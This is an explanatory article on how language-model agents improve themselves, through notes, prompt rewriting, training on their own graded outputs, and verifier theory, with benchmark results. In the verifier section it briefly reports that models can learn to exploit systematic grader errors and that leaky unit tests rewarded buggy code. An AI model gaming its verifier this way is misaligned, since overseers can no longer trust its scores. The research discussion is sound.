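# Self-improvement in language-model agents, and why developers expect models that keep learning

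## What does it mean for a language-model agent to improve itself?

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It can query a database or edit a file, read the result, and use it to choose its next action. Such an agent improves itself when a change that it produced or selected lastingly improves its performance. The change can be as small as one line in a notes file or as large as a new round of training.

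*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to make plans, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A description of an agent's parts is more useful for understanding self-improvement, because the parts are what can change.

### Weights, context window, harness, verifier

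A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that turn an input into a prediction. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and adds that even a specialist would struggle to tell what a model does from such numbers. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model often attempts tasks instead, and the program adjusts the weights according to the grade each attempt receives.

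Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights once they release it. When someone uses the model, the computer reads the weights to calculate a prediction but does not change them, so the model does not learn from a conversation the way a person would. A chat program seems to remember what the user typed ten minutes ago only because the software sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new one.

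Those messages sit in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The window's size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 128,000 tokens hold about as much as a 300-page book. Within the window, a model can pick up a new notation or writing style from a handful of examples, which researchers call in-context learning. But the essay points out that what the model learns this way is never transferred to the weights, so it is lost when the conversation ends. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones.

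The harness is the code and text around the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper about a system that updates both its harness and its weights, includes in the harness the system prompt (fixed instructions at the start of every call to the model), the code that carries out the model's tool requests, and the code that extracts a final answer. The harness also includes memory files and skill files (written instructions for a type of task). Many papers call it a "scaffold". In *Continual learning for AI agents*, LangChain, a company that sells agent software, uses "harness" only for the code and instructions that every copy of an agent shares, and calls the extra instructions and skills for a particular use "context". Here, "harness" covers both.

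The harness also determines what the model sees. In the design that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, the harness rebuilds the context window before each call from instructions, recent history and lessons from earlier sessions. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of coding agents to see how they handle a full window. mini-swe-agent has no way to handle one and crashes. SWE-agent keeps the first tool result and the most recent few and drops the rest, while Codex CLI and several others have a language model write a summary. An agent can therefore lose a lesson during the same session in which it learned it.

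The last part is the verifier, which is whatever judges an attempt. In *SIA*, it is a grading program that always gives the same score to the same answer. A verifier can also be a unit test, a proof checker, a user who complains, or a second model acting as judge, and these vary widely in reliability.

### The loop, and a misread column

Put together, these parts allow a loop of four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task.
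2. A verifier judges the attempt.
3. Something lasting in the agent changes as a result.
4. The next attempt starts from the changed agent.

Suppose a shop has an agent that answers questions about its sales database. An analyst asks for the revenue in March. The agent finds a column named `net_amt`, takes "net" to mean "after refunds", and sums the column. In this table "net" means "after tax", and refunds are still in the total, so the figure is too high. The analyst, who has the accounts, points out the error. The agent finds the refunds table, subtracts the refunds, and returns the right number.

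In the simplest case, the session ends there. When a colleague asks for April the next morning, the agent misreads `net_amt` again because its context window is empty and its weights haven't changed. It attempted the task and got a useful judgement, but skipped the third step.

Now suppose the agent writes a line in its notes file before the session ends: "`net_amt` excludes tax only; subtract refunds." The next morning, the harness loads that line into the context window, and the agent gets the April figure right the first time. The model's weights have not changed, so the mistake will come back if somebody deletes the note.

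The developer can instead collect the corrected attempt and similar ones, and train the model to go straight from the question to the correct query. The agent then no longer needs the note. It may also have learned something more general, such as checking a column's definition before adding it up. It may equally have learned something false, such as subtracting refunds everywhere, including from tables that already exclude them. The developer has to test the retrained model to find out which of these lessons it learned, whereas a note can simply be read.

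*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a note-taking agent that OpenAI uses to answer employees' questions over some 70,000 datasets, many of them confusingly alike. If a query returns no rows because of a wrong join or filter, the agent looks for the cause and tries again within the same task. When a user corrects it, or it finds a non-obvious rule, it offers to save the lesson for next time. In one case, the agent did not know how to filter for a particular experiment, which required matching an exact string in another system, until a saved memory supplied the string. On one question, the agent took 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory, and was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without it. The builders chose that question, and the comparison measures only speed. To check accuracy, the team uses a set of questions for which people have written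 the correct database query, and a grader compares the agent's query and its results with theirs.

### One operation with two targets

A little notation makes it easier to see what the note and the training run have in common. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $c$ for the harness. An agent, at version $t$, is the pair

$$A_t = (\theta_t, c_t).$$

Running it on tasks yields experience $E_t$: the attempts, what came of them, and the verdicts. An update rule $f$ takes the current agent and its experience and returns the next agent:

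$$A_{t+1} = f(A_t, E_t).$$

In the shop, $E_t$ contains the question about March, the wrong query, the analyst's correction and the right query. Saving the note is the case in which $f$ changes only the harness:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t, \qquad c_{t+1} = f_c(A_t, E_t).$$

Training on the corrected attempt is the other case:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f_\theta(A_t, E_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t.$$

A rule can do both at once. The framework comes from *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts the field by these two targets. The survey uses $\Sigma$ where the formulas above have $c$, and splits it into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Its update rule, $\mathcal{U}$, also receives all earlier versions of the agent, so that it can go back to one when a change turns out badly.

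The survey separates these two from a third quantity, the short-lived state $X_t$, which holds things like the current plan and the working memory of the task. The agent's next action depends on $\theta$, $c$ and $X_t$, but only $\theta$ and $c$ outlast the task. In the first version of the shop story, the analyst's correction changed only $X_t$, so it did not outlast the task.

This is bookkeeping, and it doesn't explain why either kind of update should work. It does put the same test to both: whether $A_{t+1}$ does better than $A_t$ on tasks that neither has seen. It also hides practical differences. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the harness as typically faster and easier to undo, and changes to the weights as slow and costly but stable, with effects across everything the model does. Letta, a company that builds memory systems for agents and so has an interest in the answer, adds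 that people can read a note and delete it, and that a note can move to a different model when a better one comes out. Training has to start over on the new model. (Letta also defines an agent as weights plus context, but its context includes the conversation so far, which Ren and colleagues would put in $X$.)

In their survey, Ren and colleagues count two kinds of change as self-improvement. An agent may edit its own harness directly, as when it writes the note, or its behaviour may only supply the data that an outside training program uses to change the weights. They count both because the agent's own conduct produced the learning signal. This generous definition includes a good deal of ordinary reinforcement learning (training a model on its own graded attempts), even when engineers chose the tasks and wrote the training code. The term is commonly used this way, and it has the same meaning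 here. A claim that a system "improves itself" therefore doesn't specify how much of $f$ the system controls.

### Four things that share a name

Revising an answer is the most limited form of what people call self-improvement in an agent. OpenAI's data agent does this whenever it repairs a faulty join and reruns the query. This improves the answer but not the agent, because neither $\theta$ nor $c$ has changed.

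Self-improvement needs a change that lasts, so not every change to a model's weights qualifies. In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a model that, when unsure about a test question, writes a similar practice question with an answer, trains briefly on it, answers the original question, and then restores its old weights. This raised accuracy by an average of 5.48 percentage points across four tool-use benchmarks. The title calls this self-improvement, and Ren and colleagues list it among the methods that improve the model. But they also require the change to endure, and by that requirement the method looks more like a way to revise one answer.

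A lasting change that doesn't help is only self-modification. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment from November 2026 in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, with the training tools switched off. The model could try out an edit up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication.

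Continual learning, which Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) also call lifelong or incremental learning in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, happens during deployment, while the agent is doing its job. It overlaps with self-improvement, but a model trained on its own attempts and then released with fixed weights has improved itself without learning continually. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a similar case, in which a company gathers successful sessions from its coding agent and uses them to train next month's model. The essay accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but argues that it isn't continual learning. Users would get a better model every month, but the agent they were using would learn nothing one day that it could use the next.

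Recursive self-improvement has a further requirement, which is that the gains must make the system better at producing more gains. The note about `net_amt` improves answers about revenue but doesn't make the agent better at taking notes. If the agent instead rewrites its note-taking instructions, and its later notes are more useful as a result, it has improved $f$ itself. Ren and colleagues describe this as the case where the update rule becomes part of what it updates. The purest form of this idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial. The weight-editing experiment was not recursive in this sense, because every session began from the original weights and so no gain fed into the next.

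### What makes continual learning effective

An agent learns continually if its deployment leaves lasting changes in it, which is nearly a yes-or-no question. Whether it learns *effectively* depends on three conditions.

- It constantly undergoes lasting updates during deployment.
- Through those updates it efficiently acquires new and useful knowledge and abilities.
- It does not catastrophically forget, that is, lose abilities it already had as the new material goes in.

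An agent can meet each of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. It may update after every task or once a month from a large batch, and it may need a single correction or a thousand examples. "Lasting" is also a matter of degree. A session that stays open throughout a three-month project preserves its lessons for as long as the project needs them, even if somebody then wipes it. Losing the lessons at that point is different from forgetting in the third condition, because a fresh session returns the agent to where it started, whereas a bad round of training can destroy something it could do before.

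The shop's agent with its notes file meets this standard fairly well. It can update after any session, it needs only one correction, and adding a line about `net_amt` will not make its French worse. It is weakest on the second condition, because it learns only a fact about one table. Coding agents that keep project notes and skill files are in much the same position, and count as early, limited continual learners.

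Some people would not count note-taking as continual learning. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, another LessWrong post, a commenter suggests that a model could learn by leaving itself notes, such as where to look first the next time a certain bug appears. The post's author replies that this falls short of "real" continual learning. In a trivial sense, the author says, a model can do anything through its context window, because it could follow the steps of any computer program written there without understanding what the program does. The two could agree on every fact about the shop's agent and still disagree about whether it is really learning. A note can record what a column name means, but it is much less clear that notes could hold what an analyst has learned after ten years in the job. If they can't, that kind of learning would have to change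 the model's weights.

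## Why can a model learn from its own output?

In the shop, the agent learned about refunds from the analyst, who had the accounts. It is harder to see what the agent could learn without the analyst. It could answer the question about March a hundred times and train on its answers, but those answers came from its own weights, so training on them shouldn't add anything. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, express this puzzle with the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a signal can lose information about its source but can't add any. Similarly, a photocopier can't restore a word missing from the page.

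One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, so a model may recognise a good answer that it rarely gives. Another is that the verifier often supplies information from outside the model. For example, whether a program passes a unit test depends on what the program does when it runs, whatever the model expected. The inequality is no obstacle in that case, because the test adds information the model did not have.

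The inequality also doesn't account for how much work it takes to use information. A 300-digit number determines its prime factors, but you might never work them out unless someone told you. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. By that measure, computation alone can create new information.

### Choosing among several attempts

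Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 20% of its attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and the verifier never makes a mistake. The chance that eight attempts include at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83.$$

The model and verifier together now solve the problem 83% of the time, although the model itself is no better than before. If a developer then trains the model on the answers that passed, as in an early method called STaR, the model may start to give such answers on its first attempt.

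The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. A model that solves the same one in five problems every time and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but it would still solve only 20% of the problems with eight attempts at each.

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are right. A verifier that accepts half of each kind passes 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so it discards half the attempts and the share of right answers stays at 30%.

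In general, let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Filtering changes the accuracy by

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The gain is positive whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, unless $p$ is 0 or 1, in which case the gain is zero because the answers are all wrong or all right. Even a verifier that rejects most right answers helps if it rejects a larger share of wrong ones.

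### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this gain into a general measure. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $J(\pi)$ for the average true score of its answers. A verifier $g$ cannot see the true score, so it assigns each answer an estimate $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$. A function $w$ converts the estimate into a weight, which in a simple filter is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution:

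$$\pi_g(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}_g(x,y)).$$

The generation-verification gap is the difference in average score:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi, g) = J(\pi_g) - J(\pi).$$

In the example with 100 attempts, the gap is $0.66 - 0.30 = 0.36$. When the model acts as its own verifier, $g$ is $\pi$, and a positive gap means it can pick out better answers than it typically gives. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In this example, the relative gap is $0.36 / 0.70$, or about 0.51. It is fairer to strong models, since a model that already scores 99% can gain only one percentage point.

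To benefit from the gap, the developer has to train the model to reproduce the reweighted answers. If the trained model falls short of them by $\varepsilon$, the improvement is at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question and having a model grade every one. On maths problems, the smallest models had gaps of about zero or below. With some grading methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model. A stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because the generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

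The same paper also tested trivia questions and sudoku. On trivia, a 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model answered 41% of questions correctly, but its gap was below one percentage point. Checking a trivia answer requires knowing the same fact as producing it. Sudoku should have a larger gap, since a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. On four-by-four puzzles, the same model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, but the 7-billion-weight version had no gap at all, so a check that is easy for a short program may still be too hard for a model.

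### Sharpening

When a model acts as its own verifier, it gets no new facts, so the gain must come from something already in its weights. Huang and colleagues trace the gain to the way models write answers one token at a time. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the best continuation has probability 0.3, so the complete answer has probability 0.18. After B, the best continuation has probability 0.9, so the complete answer has probability 0.36. A model that picks the most likely first token will start with A and miss the more likely answer.

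Finding the likeliest complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method can avoid a search that grows explosively with the length of the answer. Calculating the probability of an answer that is already written is cheap. The paper uses "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers that it rates most highly itself:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x).$$

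The self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$ can be a grade that the model writes or, in the simplest case, the log-probability of the answer. The researchers drew 50 answers per question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely token at each step. They then trained some of the models on the selected answers and found that much of the benefit could carry over to a single attempt, without repeating the search for every question.

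Sharpening works only if the model's confidence tracks correctness and the original model has a reasonable probability of giving good answers, which the paper calls coverage. In the paper's theory, a variant that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the coverage requirement.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what happens when confidence and correctness come apart. In one of their methods, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. If the majority answer has probability $m$, a full update would move it to

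$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, an answer with probability 60% goes to 75% and then to 86%, whether or not it is right. In practice, each step covers only part of this distance. When the team trained a small model on 25 maths problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward, its top answer switched between right and wrong on just three. On the other 22, it became more certain of what it already preferred.

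### How good does the verifier have to be?

An outside verifier doesn't share the model's preferences. A proof checker, for example, applies the same rules however sophisticated the proofs become. Finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a program can check a proposed one by comparing numerical values at a few points. According to He and colleagues, such checks are the way to overcome the limits of relying on a model's confidence in its own answers.

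Their own experiment supports the claim only indirectly. They trained models on arithmetic puzzles in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy kept rising without the collapse they saw with confidence rewards, but the verifier was the same model, prompted to check the sum. The result is good evidence that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, but weaker evidence about what a truly external check would add.

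Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what a faulty verifier does to reinforcement learning. In the notation of the worked example, their equation for the share of right answers during training is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning speed and $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. If $a$ exceeds $b$, accuracy climbs towards 100%, and errors only slow it down. If the two are equal, training has no direction, and if $b$ is larger, the model gets worse. The researchers added artificial errors to the grading of Python tasks and saw learning reverse at the predicted point. The equation also gives $dp/dt = 0$ when $p = 0$. An answer that the model never produces earns no reward, however good the verifier is.

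*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance in code training. The average unit-test reward peaked at 0.892 with error rates of 5% in both directions and still reached 0.869 with rates of 30%, though most settings had only one run.

These results mostly concern random errors, but real verifiers tend to err in patterns. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes how models acting as judges give credit to wrong answers, while rule-based checkers reject right answers in an unexpected format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined real sets of unit tests that let some faulty programs through. Training did not amplify the faults on average, which fits the equation, but close to half of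 the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. A model can therefore be learning the wrong thing on particular tasks even when the average is acceptable.

### Why the gains shrink

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds of self-improvement on Qwen-1.5 models, using grade-school maths problems and each model as its own verifier. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it didn't shrink noticeably more slowly in larger models. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to be right in one or a few attempts, but less likely to produce any right answer in a large batch. The researchers suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them.

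Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, fit a curve to this decline. They compare the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer with its uncertainty about the best answer that it can select from several. The difference, $G$, drives the improvement. Because ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones, $G$ shrinks as training goes on:

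$$G(t) \approx G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Here $G_0$ is the starting gap, $G_\infty$ is the level at which it settles, and $\lambda$ is the speed of the decline. Over ten passes through the data, the equation closely matched the measurements for Phi-4-mini. The model's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on the MATH benchmark and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K, an easier set. These gains are large, but they were measured on the same questions the model practised on. The researchers acknowledge that the equation describes the shape of the curve without explaining it.

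Mixing in answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised MATH scores by one to three points. It made almost no difference on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 91% and the self-trained models were already near 89%. It hardly mattered whether the outside answers came early or late in training.

Accuracy can fall with longer training. He et al. found that training on majority-vote answers at first worked as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often while its accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided this collapse, apparently because the model changed too little to damage its general abilities.

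A model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong still improved on other maths tests. Some apparent learning must therefore have little to do with the answers in the training set. Song and colleagues found, for example, that two of the models in their experiment gained more in the first round than the gap allowed because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

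### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one to begin with. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. In one version, the procedure stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

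| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews, no outside help | With correct answers as a stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The stop signal helped because it kept the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones. Without it, GPT-3.5 spoiled more answers on GSM8K than it corrected. A strong model has few mistakes to repair, so spoiling even a small share of its correct answers can lower its accuracy. At 95.5% accuracy, a reviewer that repairs half the mistakes does net harm if it spoils more than about 2.4% of the correct answers.

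The paper also disputes some earlier successes. On a constrained writing task, a model given clearer instructions at the start scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered its score to 75.1. On GSM8K, three copies of a model debating for two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy, but a majority vote over the same number of answers reached 88.2%.

That last result complicates the paper's title. A single answer scored 76.7%, so voting gained more than 11 points using only the model's own output. The experiments show that these models were poor at reviewing one answer on request, but they don't rule out that a model's answers contain usable information about which of them is right. Sharpening depends only on that information.

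Developers have since trained models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods, SCoRe and S²R, which use reinforcement learning to teach revision. S²R rewards both the final result and the steps towards it. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate category, in which a model learns self-correction during training and later uses it without outside feedback. This weakens the 2023 conclusion as a claim about what models can do. It weakens the underlying point less, because rewarding a correct result during training still requires a way to judge correctness.

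Self-correction is still unreliable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that self-critique gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that it can't supply a missing fact. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites findings that self-correction can still lower scores on harder tests. Greater ability may not be enough to fix this. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a 2026 paper by Li found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the errors that remain in a strong model are deeper. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy in small models that were given a signal based on the correct answer. The paper used this signal on the reasoning that a model that fails with such help would also fail without it.

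### Model collapse

The other main objection is that training on generated text damages a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied a chain of models, each trained on text the previous one wrote. They describe a process they call model collapse, in which rare material disappears first and later models drift towards a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

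Sampling alone is enough to make successive models lose rare phrases. Suppose a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, and a model generates a thousand phrases to train its successor. The chance that this phrase never appears is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it is missing, a successor that copies the frequencies in its data will never produce it, and neither will any later model. Each generation loses more phrases in this way.

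When OPT-125m, a small language model, was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then on text from its predecessors, its performance worsened over the generations, although the models still learned part of the task. Performance declined only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested that second condition. They trained series of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, error on the test set rose. When the new stories were added to the original ones, error stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger size of the accumulated set explains only part of the difference.

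A simplified mathematical model in the same paper explains the difference. When new data replace old, every round adds a similar amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, the error added in round $i$ shrinks in proportion to $1/i^2$, because the new data make up a smaller and smaller part of the whole. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded. Accumulating data protects some other systems less well. In image models, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses faded from generated faces.

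*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists the same two remedies, keeping the old data or regularly adding real data. Both prevent decline, but neither makes a model better than the data it started with. The chains in these experiments had no verifier, so each model learned from its predecessor's mistakes as readily as from its successes. A verifier can remove many of the mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily protect rare material, as the loss of variety in the Qwen experiments shows. It would be safer for the shop to keep the analyst's corrected queries in every later training set, alongside any new queries the model writes.

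## How much does an agent gain by rewriting its notes, prompts and skills?

An agent can gain several percentage points, and sometimes more than ten, by rewriting its notes and prompts while its weights stay fixed. These gains come from tests that used one kind of task at a time. When researchers changed the kind of task partway through, average gains were between one and four points. When another team shuffled the task order, web-browsing agents with saved lessons did worse than agents with none.

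The shop's agent made this kind of change when it saved its line about `net_amt`, and the memory and skill files in commercial agents work the same way.

Two systems from 2023 introduced much of what current agents do. Reflexion had an agent write down why an attempt failed and read that reflection before trying again. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working programs as skills and reused them. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) argues that Reflexion and similar methods can't accumulate knowledge over the long term because they build their context for a single interaction.

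### Storing lessons

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, gave an agent a store of lessons that starts empty and grows with every task. Each task goes through five steps:

1. The harness converts the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the most similar past tasks.
2. It adds the lessons from those tasks to the system prompt, and the agent attempts the new task.
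3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
4. The model writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. Successes yield strategies, and failures yield warnings.
5. The harness adds the new lessons to the store.

The main test was WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The store raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps. On SWE-Bench-Verified, where an agent fixes reported bugs in real software, Flash gained 4.6 points and Pro gained 3.4.

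Agents did better when they also saved lessons from failed attempts. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that saves successful routines for reuse, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also received failures, probably because a failed routine can be useful as a warning but not as something to copy.

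The judge in step 3 agreed with the true outcome only 72.7% of the time, but success rates were similar with simulated judges whose accuracies ranged from 70% to 90%. Reinforcement learning also tolerates random errors, but its training averages over thousands of verdicts, whereas a single wrong lesson stays in the store in full and the harness can retrieve it repeatedly.

### Rewriting the prompt

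Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that improves a system's prompts by trial and error. It needs a set of training tasks, a way to score them, and a simple prompt to start from. It then repeats this loop:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few training tasks.
2. It collects the record of each attempt, the score, and any explanation from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
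3. A language model reads all of this, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA tests it on a larger validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

The choice in step 1 matters a good deal. Suppose prompt A solves 70% of the validation tasks and prompt B solves 60%, but B solves one that A never does. A method that always builds on the best prompt would discard B. GEPA keeps any prompt that leads on at least one task, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and more often picks prompts that lead on many tasks. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's approach raised scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best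 prompt.

In one system, the model answers a question by searching twice. The starting prompt for the second search was one line telling the model to produce a query. GEPA rewrote it to tell the model to look for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on this benchmark rose from 38% to 69%.

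Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9, and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights, raised Qwen3 8B's average by only 3.7 points, although it used 24,000 attempts per benchmark and GEPA averaged about 3,900. GEPA probably needs fewer attempts because an error message contains much more information than a score of zero. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a set of contest maths problems, by 38% to 32%, and the two were almost level on the other maths benchmark.

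Unlike trained weights, a prompt written for one model can also help another. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points.

The same search can make a prompt worse. When the researchers rewarded GEPA for lowering the score, it kept the task instructions and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. An edit that looks harmless can therefore do a lot of damage, and an agent that doesn't test changes to its own prompt would have no warning.

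### Rewriting the rest of the harness

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, falls between a store of lessons and a rewritten prompt. The agent attempts tasks, reflects on the results, and revises a growing "playbook" of advice. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also evolves the procedure for writing the advice. It claims higher accuracy than ACE on training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts, though the comparison comes from the paper proposing the rival method.

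*Meta-Harness* (2026) can change much more, including the agent's memory, how it checks its work, and the code that determines when to call the model. According to *HERO* (2026), which adapted the method, a coding agent reads the source code, run records and validation scores of earlier harnesses, then writes new ones. The system tests these and keeps the promising ones for the next round. In *HERO*'s version, GPT-5 wrote three candidates per round for 4 to 11 rounds, and the original harness stayed in place if no candidate beat it.

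*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness found a harness for classifying a stream of texts that was more accurate on average than ACE and several simpler methods, and used less of the context window. The paper also notes that Meta-Harness relies on a separate frontier system, such as Claude Code, to write the harness for another model. This is self-improvement only in a loose sense, because the system that learns does not itself work out what to change.

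### When the tasks change

Most of these results come from improving and testing an agent on the same benchmark. A deployed agent is more likely to get database questions one month and customer requests the next. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness on four task streams that change in this way.

Each stream was divided into blocks of 50 training tasks, all from a single group. The agent, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, kept one harness throughout. It was not told which group a task belonged to or when a new block began, and after each training task it found out only whether it had succeeded. After every block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on new tasks from all the groups in the stream, including those the agent had not yet reached. The agent attempted each test task eight times.

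The table gives the final change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the groups in each stream.

| Stream | What changes | GEPA | ReasoningBank | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Three databases in turn | −1.7 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | Whether requests have details missing | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain | Science experiments, then software tools, then a database | +6.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
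| Compound | Two databases, then both kinds of tool request | +5.8 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| Mean | | +3.7 | +2.5 | +1.4 |

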